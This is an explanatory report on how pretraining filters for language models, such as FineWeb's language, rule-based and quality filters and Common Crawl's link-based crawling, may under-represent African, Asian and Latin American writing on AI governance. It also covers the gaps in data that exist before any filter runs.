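# Do pretraining filters erase non-Western perspectives on AI governance?

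## How web pages become training text, and which writing is at issue

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from web text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with a chosen manner and values. Much of the web is advertising, menus, spam and repetition, so before pretraining, developers run the pages through a series of automatic filters that remove most of the text.

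Filters that remove junk from training data can also remove valuable writing about how societies should govern AI. If they drop such writing more often when it comes from Africa, Asia or Latin America, or when it isn't in English, models may learn a mostly Western account of AI's risks, who may legitimately control it and what regulation is for. No known study measures this directly. The evidence comes from research on related questions, and interpreting it requires knowing something about what the filters do and being careful about what "non-Western" means.

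### From web page to training text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a filtering pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline produced FineWeb, an open collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text, built at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Commercial developers often keep their methods secret, so FineWeb is good evidence of how filtering can work but weaker evidence of what any particular company does.

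In an invented example, a policy institute in Nairobi publishes an English article arguing that Kenya should write its own AI law instead of copying Europe's, with a Swahili summary above the article. Similar real pages exist. For example, CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argues in English that African values and experiences call for home-grown rules.

Crawling comes first. Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007, supplies the raw pages for FineWeb and most other open training sets. Its crawler follows links and fetches only part of the web each time. If few sites link to the institute, or its server blocks crawlers, the article may never enter the archive and so would be missing before any filtering starts.

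Next, a program has to separate the article from the rest of the page. Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, and that models did better when trained on text from a stricter extraction tool. However, a stricter tool might mistake a Swahili summary in a coloured side box for boilerplate and leave it out, and it cannot recover recommendations that the institute published as an image.

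FineWeb then checks the page's address against a blocklist of adult sites and runs the text through a small classifier that guesses its language and gives a score. FineWeb keeps the page only if its score for English is at least 0.65. The Swahili summary lowers that score. A short summary probably does no harm, but if the institute published English and Swahili versions of similar length on the same page, the score could fall below the threshold and FineWeb would discard both. It would automatically remove an all-Swahili page, as intended for an English dataset.

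Rule-based filters apply fixed tests to the remaining text. FineWeb takes some of these tests from earlier datasets. One drops any page containing a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of stray computer code. A badly embedded chart could leave a bracket in the Kenyan article and cause the whole page to be dropped. Another test deletes lines with "cookie policy" or "terms-of-use" statements. This removes boilerplate from most sites, but could also remove relevant lines from an article about data protection.

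Penedo and colleagues also made rules of their own. They computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse batch of pages from a 2013 crawl, and drew 16 candidate rules from values that were more common in the worse batch. They kept the three that most improved the test scores of small models, so "quality" here meant, in part, usefulness for those tests. The rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. In trials, the three rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

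An article in continuous prose passes these filters easily, but a policy brief may not. If a page has 40 lines, and headings, bullet points and footnotes leave only four ending in a full stop, the share is 10%, which is low enough for the page to be removed, whether the brief comes from Brussels or from outside the West.

Deduplication removes near-copies. FineWeb's method targets pages that are at least 75% alike, groups them into clusters and keeps one page at random from each. If a London news site reprints the Kenyan article, the London copy may be the one kept. An audit based on web addresses would then record the loss of a Kenyan page, even though the Kenyan argument is still in the training text.

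The researchers first tried deduplicating all 96 snapshots together. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in the 2013 snapshot they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertising and more lists of keywords. So they deduplicated each snapshot separately, which cut the collection from about 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. This method unintentionally gives extra weight to old, stable, well-linked sites, because a page that the crawler fetched in thirty snapshots can appear thirty times in the result.

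Quality scoring attracts more suspicion than any other step. It uses a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by their likeness to chosen examples or by predicting the rating a larger model would give them. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI scored pages by their likeness to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Penedo and colleagues used predicted ratings to make FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version of FineWeb. They had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small model to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, about 9%.

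Llama 3 was told to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. That was a reasonable precaution, but the Kenyan article's readers are officials and lawyers, so it might score a 2 because of its technical level rather than because it is about Kenya.

In the last step, mixing, developers combine web text with other sources, such as books, code and encyclopedias, and set each one's weight, or how often to draw on it. This report also counts lowering a source's weight as filtering, because a page in a source with a very low weight has little effect on the model even if it is never deleted.

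Developers have good reasons to filter this way. Small models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher than those trained on FineWeb, with 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of science questions. But developers also use these gains to choose their filters. Penedo and colleagues made most of their design choices by training pairs of small models and comparing them on eight benchmarks of this kind. If a filter removed every Kenyan article on AI law, those eight scores would hardly change, and the people choosing the filter would have no sign of a problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition of quality filters among the places where developers' values enter a model unstated.

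### Governance writing from outside the West

In the rest of this report, "governance writing" means laws, strategies, scholarship, journalism and advocacy about how AI should be controlled, by whom and for whose benefit. It excludes technical papers and product news. For example, it includes an editorial on whether foreign firms should pay for Indian training data but not a report on a new data centre in Chennai.

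Two of the largest countries outside the West have taken nearly opposite approaches to controlling AI. Brazil has a bill for a binding general law. Senator Pacheco first filed it as *Bill on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Pacheco, 2023), with the stated purpose of protecting fundamental rights and ensuring safe and reliable systems, for the benefit of people, democracy and scientific development. The version that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 sorts AI systems into risk levels according to their effect on human life and fundamental rights, and sets obligations for each level (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

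Brazil's AI bill is still not law. The president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed the vote in June 2026 because the deputy in charge had not finished the report on the bill and the two houses had yet to agree, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) counted 37 other proposals attached to the bill. In early November, Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still described it as a bill before the Chamber that would make AI developers pay rights holders.

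The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), rest on seven principles, or "sutras". Most of them, such as accountability and fairness, would fit in a European document, but one is "Innovation over Restraint". According to *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025), a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners, the ministry's most senior official, S. Krishnan, stressed at the launch that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage. In February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau (2026) again put innovation ahead of restraint, alongside plans for a governance group, an expert committee and an AI safety institute.

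Who should control AI is a separate argument. The first guiding principle of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is "Local First", under which Africans should develop and assess AI mainly to meet African needs, and in ways that preserve the continent's cultures and customs. The strategy invokes Ubuntu, a Southern African ethic it describes as respect for the community over the individual. Under the heading of African values, it lists the risk that technology built elsewhere may weaken national sovereignty and civil liberties, or appropriate and misrepresent indigenous knowledge. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives 2025 to 2030 as the proposed implementation period.

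China's government also writes about sovereignty and development, but as a power with technology to offer. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an international public good and appeals to global solidarity. In a translation of the full text from China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan also urges support for countries of the Global South so that they can develop AI according to their own national conditions. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that a newer plan followed on 17 July 2026, with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, to narrow a global "intelligence divide".

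In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argue that the main AI risks in the Global South today have less to do with the systemic failures at the centre of Northern safety debates than with long-standing patterns of extraction and exclusion. Countries can miss the technology's gains and still be locked into a supply chain that takes value out of them. Their examples include contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some horrific, often with little or no counselling.

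These texts do not share a single non-Western position. Brazil's bill would create binding rules, which India's guidelines don't call for. The African Union fears dependence on outside technology, yet it asks foreign partners for help with data and computing power and quotes McKinsey and PwC on the growth that AI could bring. It also treats safety as an African concern, and calls for an annual African conference on AI safety and security. Views also differ within countries, as the nearly 200 amendments to the Brazilian bill in the Senate suggest.

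Some of this writing also overlaps heavily with Western writing. The risk levels in Brazil's bill resemble the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which the African Union's strategy describes as risk-based. If a filter dropped the Brazilian bill, a model would learn less about Brazil, but its training text would still include thousands of European pages on regulating by risk. The arguments about Ubuntu and indigenous knowledge probably have far fewer substitutes.

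### Where the labels fail

"Global South" is a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and Oceania. The term groups places, so living in one of these countries doesn't imply any particular opinion. It also doesn't mean the same as "non-Western". Japan is non-Western on most accounts but isn't part of the Global South, and many Brazilians think of their country as Western. Anthony and colleagues use "Global South" for states and institutions, and "Global Majority" for people and communities with a history of exploitation or marginalisation, partly because they think many of the same harms reach marginalised groups in Europe and North America.

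In this report, a non-Western perspective is a position on AI governance argued from the interests, institutions or traditions of a society outside Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. This definition is usable, but it is easy to find or imagine texts that are hard to classify under it.

| Text | Place | Language | Whose position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article by a Nigerian scholar at a British university | Nigeria by origin, Britain by web address | English | The scholar's own, which could be anything |
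| Action plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China | English | The Chinese government's |
| German charity's report on Kenyan data workers | Germany | German or English | The charity's, and the workers' where it quotes them |
| Paper by Anthony and colleagues | United States, by publisher | English | Critics of governance led from the Global North |

A web address is a poor guide to a text's perspective, as the Nigerian scholar's article shows. A program that sorts by web domain would classify the article as British, and a filter that favours British university sites would keep it. Whether it contains a non-Western perspective depends on its content, which might be the African Union's case about sovereignty or a close reading of British case law.

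The Chinese ministry's text clearly fits the definition, but including it makes people uneasy because those who worry about lost perspectives seldom have a ministry in mind. It is official prose written in English for foreign readers, so it should easily pass an English-language filter. If texts like it made up most of what remained from China, a count of non-Western pages would look respectable even though the filter had removed Chinese critics of their own government's policy who wrote in Chinese.

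The German charity's report is hard to classify because it contains both Kenyan and German perspectives. The passages that present a Kenyan worker's demands, which may not appear in print anywhere else, give a Kenyan perspective. The charity's own recommendations to the Bundestag give a German organisation's view of Kenya. Both can appear on the same page, which a filter keeps or drops as a whole. The paper by Anthony and colleagues is a somewhat similar case, since the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published it.

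### Four kinds of loss

A filter can remove pages based on the author's location, the language, the topic, or the position taken. Complaints about filtering tend to conflate these losses, which often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

Loss by place occurs if a quality classifier scores the Nairobi institute's English writing lower than similar English writing from London on the same subject. The institute's argument may still remain in the training text if enough people elsewhere make it.

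Filtering by language produces a different pattern of loss, because it removes text regardless of subject. FineWeb's English threshold removes the Portuguese text of Brazil's bill along with Portuguese cooking sites and any Portuguese translation of a European law. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), written in English for a Brazilian civil-society group, explains the Senate's text and would pass that threshold. The filter can therefore remove the original while keeping a Brazilian account of it, and an English-only model may never be trained on what that account leaves out.

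A filter that removed pages by subject would affect writing from Brussels and Nairobi alike. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, grouped them by topic, and found that the educational classifier had raised the share of "History, Culture, Politics" and lowered that of "Business, Finance, Law". Governance writing falls under both headings, so the classifier might raise the share of essays on colonialism and AI while lowering that of commentaries on draft statutes. This is a guess from the topic labels, since nobody separated out the governance pages.

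The word "erasure" properly describes only loss by viewpoint, in which removal leaves a position much rarer in the training text than in the source material. A filter can cause this without testing for opinion. For example, a filter that uses a list of obscene words could remove articles about content moderators more often than articles about innovation policy, because articles about moderators have to name what the moderators look at.

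A filter can keep the same share of pages from two countries and still remove most of the pages that make a particular argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool holds 1,000 governance pages from Kenya and 1,000 from Britain, and that 200 of the Kenyan pages and none of the British ones argue that foreign control of AI threatens national sovereignty. That argument appears in 10% of the pool. If the filter keeps 400 pages from each country, the retention rate (the share of a group's pages that the filter keeps) is 40% for both. The retention ratio (one rate divided by the other) is 1, so an audit by place would find equal treatment. But if only 20 of the 400 remaining Kenyan pages make the sovereignty argument, it appears in 20 of the 800 pages in the training text, or 2.5%.

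A cruder filter might keep 400 British pages and only 200 Kenyan ones, regardless of what they argue. Kenya's retention ratio would then be 0.5, which looks much worse, but about 40 of the 600 remaining pages, or 6.7%, would still make the sovereignty argument. This filter is plainly unfair to Kenyans, yet it does less damage to that argument than the earlier filter, which seemed fair.

Known audits of pretraining filters sort pages by place, language or subject. FineWeb's creators compared topics and also looked for bias in words related to gender, religion and age, chosen because English-speaking countries treat these groups as sensitive or protected. No known audit sorts pages by the view of AI governance they express, so anyone who says that filters erase or preserve a particular view is inferring it from a measurement of something else.

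## The competing answers

Such indirect evidence can lead people to four different answers about what filters do to non-Western views. The answers conflict less than they first seem to, because each emphasizes a different stage between a page's publication and a model's reply.

### Filters judge whose language counts

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) argues that quality filtering, which developers often treat as neutral cleaning, carries a value judgement. Developers train classifiers like GPT-3's to recognise good text using web pages and books written by a fairly narrow group of people. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection used to train GPT-2, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites included British and American news outlets. Seven of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often are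 US presidents. A classifier trained on such examples will tend to give lower scores to writing that differs from them, even when the difference doesn't affect accuracy or usefulness.

Gururangan and colleagues call the result a "language ideology", a term from sociolinguistics for the often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify its place in society. In their view, nobody can build a training set without adopting one, so developers should state their choice and defend it. When they tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on US high-school newspapers, it favoured schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Applying this to the Nairobi policy institute takes some guesswork. A filter that picks up differences between American schools may well pick up differences between countries, but the institute's staff are probably urban graduates, whose prose the filter might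 also favour.

Other researchers make similar claims about other filters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) warns that blocklists can harm particular communities by removing a disproportionate amount of minority-related content. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that language detectors can overlook English pages from parts of the world where English isn't the main language, especially Asia. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim. It audits word lists and toxicity filters, and uses the term "epistemic erasure" for the disproportionate removal of mentions of marginalised groups, both before pretraining and when people use the model. But a sentence can mention Central Americans without expressing a Central American's opinion, so the audit doesn't show that a viewpoint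 has been lost.

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave that name to wrongs done to people as knowers. She describes two main forms, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credit. Fricker's example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Herbert Greenleaf dismisses Marge Sherwood's well-founded suspicion about his son's disappearance as female intuition. In hermeneutical injustice, society lacks a concept that a disadvantaged group needs to understand or explain its own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women who suffered it struggled to say what was wrong.

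It is debatable whether a filter can commit either form of injustice. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires a listener to misjudge a speaker out of prejudice, and a classifier has no feelings about the people whose writing it sorts. Maitra (2010) notes in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker also sets aside unfair distributions of goods such as information, and a training set with too little African writing looks at first like one of those. Hermeneutical injustice fits better because it can arise from a gap in the ideas people share, without anyone being at fault. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extend it to models that lack the concepts to interpret some people's experience. If filters removed most explanations of Ubuntu as a basis for AI policy, a model might restate an African proposal in terms of individual rights,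 and neither its developer nor its user would notice the substitution. Kay and colleagues also report the criticism that Fricker gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas earlier.

### The shortage comes before the filters

A filter can only remove what a crawler has collected. If the web holds little writing from poorer countries, and the crawl samples it unevenly, even a fair filter will leave a mostly Western training set.

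Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, trace the imbalance to long before computers. Institutions in Europe and North America made most of the maps, atlases and encyclopaedias, so they decided how reference works described the rest of the world, and digital platforms inherited those descriptions. What the paper calls "availability bias" favours material that is easy to crawl and index, which is mostly in English, from the Global North and from established institutions. It disadvantages oral traditions, smaller languages and local archives behind paywalls. Kerche and colleagues regard such bias as intrinsic to generative AI and doubt that developers could correct it by adding data.

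Even before filtering, Common Crawl's crawler takes more pages from domains that many other sites link to, directly or indirectly. Baack (2024), who interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, argues that this makes digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) observed that Common Crawl over-represents younger English speakers from developed countries. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 of the 7,613 existing languages supply most training data.

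Suppose, for illustration, that African authors write 10% of the world's governance pages but only 2% of those in the crawl. A filter with a retention ratio of 0.5 for African pages would then reduce their share to about 1%. The crawl would account for eight percentage points of the loss and the filter for only one, so a campaigner with a small budget might do better to get African sites linked and crawled than to argue about filter thresholds. But the filter would still halve what the crawl had left, and the discarded half might include the only pages that make a particular argument.

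Collecting pages is also hard to separate cleanly from filtering them. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) presents a method that selects pretraining data by a site's position in the web's link network, without looking at the text. According to the paper, this risks under-representing regions and languages with less interconnected sites, though it includes no systematic measurement of the effect. A developer who applied the method to Common Crawl could be favouring well-linked sites twice, once in the crawl and once in the filter.

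### Filters help formal writing from anywhere

Much of what filters remove is junk, while laws, strategies and scholarship are mostly long, impersonal and carefully edited. If filters discard junk at a higher rate than policy papers, policy papers will make up a larger share of what is left, whether they come from Brussels or Nairobi. No known author makes this argument about governance writing, but most of its premises have been published.

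Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to tell a small set of good documents from a large web collection. For an ideal classifier of this type, a page's score is

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is the probability of finding such a page in the good set and p(web) the probability of finding it in the web collection. Suppose that policy essays make up one in 10,000 documents in the good set and one in 100,000 on the web. They would score 10/11, or about 0.91, although they are rare in both. Product listings that were equally rare in the good set but made up one in 100 web pages would score about 0.01. A page can therefore score well mainly by being unlike the bulk of the web, which is encouraging for a Kenyan essay with few close relatives in the good set.

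Their experiments support the same conclusion. Stricter filtering generally raised small models' scores on science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the good documents used as examples. This suggests the gain came more from removing noise than from finding text like those examples. But a real classifier has to judge a page by its wording, and Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the "quality" it captures is close to similarity of style or subject. Such a classifier would favor an essay written like a World Bank report over one written like a sermon or a manifesto.

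The subject of governance writing, at least, may help it pass filters. In the school-newspaper study, opinion pieces about politics scored higher than those about food, and Lucy and colleagues found that a widely used set of filtering rules removed relatively few pages from law websites.

Filtering can increase governance writing's share of the training text while reducing the non-Western share of that governance writing. If filtering tripled the Kenyan share of the training text and multiplied the British share by five, British positions would be more dominant than before. Formality also varies within a country. Ministries and law firms write impersonal prose, whereas a content moderator describing the job is likely to write "I", and Gururangan and colleagues found lower scores for pieces with first- or second-person pronouns. A filter that scores text this way could keep the Kenyan government's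 view of AI and remove many Kenyan workers' views.

### Post-training and prompts decide what models say

A model's answers depend on post-training and users' questions as well as on pretraining. Someone who asks for the African Union's objections to imported AI may well get a good answer if the union's AI strategy appeared a few times in the model's training text, and an assistant with web search can look it up. If so, the exact mix of pretraining text matters little as long as a decent account of each position survives filtering.

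No one clearly defends this argument either, though some developers act as if they accept it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a sharp fall in interest in using pretraining filters to reduce harm, in favour of post-training measures. The closest statement of the argument comes from Common Crawl's director, who told Baack that removing pages from the internet was the wrong way to change a model's behaviour: "You have to do it at the point of use". But the director was defending a complete archive, not claiming that pretraining text has no effect.

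Kerche and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT partly supports both sides. They asked it 20.3 million questions, each forcing a choice between two places. ChatGPT most often refused or answered inconsistently when the comparison was insulting, such as which country's people are more stupid. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that post-training with human feedback explains this, although they couldn't inspect the model to prove it. But the model readily ranked countries on matters such as safety and political stability. Questions about who should control AI are more like questions about political stability than insulting ones, so post-training that aims to prevent offence may have little effect on the model's answers to them.

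The argument is weakest when a question doesn't mention a place. If a user asks for the main risks of AI, nothing in the question points to Accra or Brasília, so the user gets the model's default answer. People who have never heard the case about sovereignty can't ask for it by name. Experiments can test whether the default survives post-training by varying the amount of text about AI in the pretraining data.

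### Writing whose owners want it left out

Some of the people whose writing is at issue don't want it included in training data. Lucy and colleagues point out that removal isn't always bad, since creators may object to training over copyright or lack of consent. Baack reports that a growing number of rights holders, including the *New York Times*, block Common Crawl's crawler to keep their work out of AI training.

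An essay in Bot Populi, from a series that informed IT for Change's work on AI and culture, makes a broader objection. It accepts that training sets under-represent many languages and knowledge traditions, but argues that if developers fill the gap by scraping, communities supply the data and get no say in its use, which it calls "extractive inclusion". It uses "epistemic erasure" in almost the opposite sense to Stranisci and colleagues, to mean that training absorbs a community's knowledge and strips away its context.

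One alternative the essay proposes is shared control of training data, with a right for communities to refuse. Another is Indigenous data sovereignty, under which Indigenous communities govern how others collect, store and reuse their cultural knowledge. Stranisci and colleagues also want developers to follow data-sovereignty principles. Someone can consistently object both to filters that discard a community's writing and to companies that take it without permission.

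The objection applies unevenly to governance writing. The African Union published its strategy to persuade people, and legislatures want the public to know their laws. A newspaper that sells its journalism has more reason to refuse, as does a community whose traditional knowledge appears in somebody else's report. Filters don't check for these wishes, so they drop a page whose owner would have refused only by chance. Even with a perfectly fair filter, refusals could skew the training text toward ministries and business groups if critics of foreign AI companies opt out more often.

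### Where the answers part

Measurement can't settle whether a community should have a right of refusal, but the rest of the disagreement is mostly about four factual questions. The last matters most to anyone concerned mainly with models' answers, because losing many pages would do little harm in that respect if it didn't affect the answers.

| Question | Finding that would make filters look more important | Finding that would make them look less important |
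|---|---|---|
| How much non-Western governance writing is missing before any filter runs? | The crawl contains a good share of what people have published | The crawl already lacks most of it |
| Does place still count when the subject is the same? | Filters drop Nairobi's articles on AI law more often than London's | Filters treat the two alike |
| How do languages other than English fare? | Filters drop good Swahili or Portuguese pages more often than good English ones | Good pages fare equally well, but some languages have fewer of them |
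| Does the loss reach the model's answers? | Models trained on differently filtered text still give different answers after post-training | Post-training or an ordinary prompt removes the difference |

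## What is missing before any filter runs

### How much has been written

Early surveys of AI ethics documents found almost nothing from Africa or Latin America. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines. The United States had produced 20, Britain 14, the EU's institutions and other member states 19, and India one. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

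Part of that gap came from the search. Jobin and colleagues worked through four web pages of links, typed English phrases such as "ethical AI" into Google, and followed up the references in the documents they found. They accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which excluded anything Brazil's government had published only in Portuguese. They acknowledged that this may have tilted the collection towards English.

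*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents from 37 countries, mostly drawn from two existing inventories. Its team, based largely in southern Brazil, could also read Portuguese and Spanish. The United States supplied 58 documents, Britain 24, Germany 20 and China 11. Latin America supplied seven, three of them Brazilian, while India and the whole of Africa supplied one each. The larger sample and the team's ability to read Portuguese and Spanish raised Latin America's share from zero to 3.5%.

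Corrêa and colleagues doubted their own result, noting that 17 of the African Union's 55 members already had data-protection laws and that Mauritius had an AI strategy. They thought their limited languages, the lack of representative databases and not knowing where to look might explain the shortage. They had also left out academic papers, where some of the African discussion was taking place. These surveys are therefore good evidence that Western institutions dominated published lists of AI principles in the late 2010s, but weaker evidence about governance writing as a whole.

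The number of national AI strategies has since grown quickly. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, checked 205 states one by one and found 95 published strategies by the end of 2025, up from 49 at the end of 2020, with 30 more in preparation. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica.

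The broadest count comes from the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers gathered evidence in 135 countries, working in their own languages and legal systems. They found that 126 of the 135 governments had made some commitment on responsible AI. *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (African Wireless Communications, 2026) reports that between the two editions, the average number of the index's topics covered by a Global South country's policies rose from 2.5 to 4.7, while the Northern average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. The ratio of the Northern average to the Southern one therefore fell from more than 3 to less than 2.5. Because one long strategy can cover several topics, these averages don't show how many documents exist.

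The amount of text is probably more lopsided than the number of policies. Ghana and the United States each have one entry in a count of national strategies, but American states passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Binding law also tends to attract explainers, compliance guides and court cases. Adams and colleagues found that where a policy covered one of their topics, it was binding in 58% of cases in the North and 22% in the South. Counts of enacted laws also omit some busy debates, such as the one over Brazil's general AI bill, which has dozens of proposals attached but wouldn't be counted until it passed.

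Databases of policy documents show what a researcher can easily collect, which is closer to what a crawler might find. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a collection of 242 regulatory documents from 68 jurisdictions, built for a question-answering system. North America has 95 and South America has six. Most are in English, and only 47 are in their original language. The paper attributes the imbalance to regulatory approaches and the availability of documents, not to how actively each region regulates. The OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator* (2025) covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, but national contact points and OECD analysts add its entries, and it records official initiatives, not what newspapers, unions and campaigners write. No known count covers all AI governance writing by country, let alone by language.

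National AI strategies share much of their content. Faveri and Bhasin analysed 74 of them and found that 71 supported national AI research and 68 endorsed ethical use. The strategies differed far more over human rights, public participation and principles such as inclusion, so a model trained without one country's strategy would be most likely to miss that country's position on these topics.

### What the crawler fetches

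Each Common Crawl snapshot holds a few billion pages, and the crawler has to decide how many to take from each site. The link-based ranking that Baack described is known as harmonic centrality. A site's score is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where x is the site, y is each other site from which a reader could reach it by following links, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links on the way. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds a half, and so on.

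Suppose that four sites link directly to the Nairobi policy institute, 50 more are two links away and 300 are three links away. Its score is 4 + 25 + 100, or 129. If 100 obscure Kenyan sites add links to it, the score rises by 100. But if one Washington think tank with links from 10,000 other sites adds a link, the score rises by about 5,000, assuming that none of those sites was connected to the institute before. Citations from famous sites therefore raise an institute's rank much more than local readership does. An institute that takes part in Western debates may rank well, while the crawl may include only a few pages from one that argues mainly with its own parliament.

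English is the main language of somewhat more than 40% of the pages in recent snapshots. Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French each account for very roughly 5%, and Portuguese for about 2%. Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, accounts for around 0.2%, and Swahili for around 0.01%.

These shares come from an automatic language detector, so the figures for small languages are shaky. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers to label Common Crawl text in 109 languages. They had to use detectors to choose candidate pages, because volunteers could not realistically read random pages until they found their own language. They acknowledge this as a limitation of the dataset, but it also suggests how rare such pages are.

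Language shares overstate the shortage of governance writing from some places. India's AI guidelines and the African Union's strategy are both available in English, and much African and Indian scholarship on AI governance appears only in English. Language shares are a better guide for Brazil and Senegal, where lawmakers debate in Portuguese and French.

The best-known count by country comes from Dodge and colleagues' 2021 study of C4, an English dataset that Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge's team looked up server locations for a sample of web addresses and found that about 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers.

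The location of a server is a poor guide to who wrote the page. A Lagos newspaper that rents server space in Virginia counts as American. A newspaper that uses a delivery network might too, because the network stores copies of the site in many countries and sends each reader one of them. These errors don't cancel out, because publishers in countries with few data centres have more reason to rent abroad than American publishers do. The true Nigerian share must be higher than Dodge and colleagues' figure, perhaps many times higher, but their method can't show by how much.

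### Laws that are not web pages

Governments often publish laws and strategies as PDF files, and many pipelines that prepare training text process only HTML, the code of ordinary web pages. Common Crawl's ready-made text comes from HTML, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note, and so does FineWeb's. A strategy that exists only as a PDF never reaches the language detector or quality classifier in such a pipeline.

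Common Crawl collects some PDFs, but for most of its history it cut off every file at about one megabyte. An illustrated government strategy can easily exceed that limit. A truncated web page is still mostly readable, but a truncated PDF may not open properly because the index that software needs to find its contents is at the end of the file.

Text is also harder to extract from scans. When a ministry posts a scan of a signed decree, the file contains pictures of words, so a developer has to run character recognition. This costs much more than ordinary extraction and tends to make more mistakes in scripts and languages with fewer training examples. Some parliamentary sites send an almost empty page and rely on the reader's browser to run a program that fetches the text. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, so it stores the page without the text.

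Auditors can mistake a gap in the crawl for a loss caused by a filter. Suppose the Nairobi institute publishes its 60-page proposal for a Kenyan AI law as a PDF, and links to it from a page with a title, a two-sentence summary and a download button. The crawler collects that page but not the PDF, and a rule-based filter then discards the page for having too little text. An auditor comparing the pages before and after filtering would record one Kenyan governance page lost to the filter. But the proposal was missing before the filter ran, and a more lenient filter would have saved only the two-sentence summary.

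Western governments publish PDFs too, so format creates a gap between countries only if some offer web versions more often than others. The EU offers its AI Act as a web page in each official language, alongside the PDF, and Britain's government encourages its departments to publish in HTML. The African Union and India's ministry distributed their main AI documents as PDFs. These are only a few examples, and nobody seems to have compared formats across countries. News reports and law-firm summaries in HTML preserve some of what the missing files contain, though usually not the reasoning.

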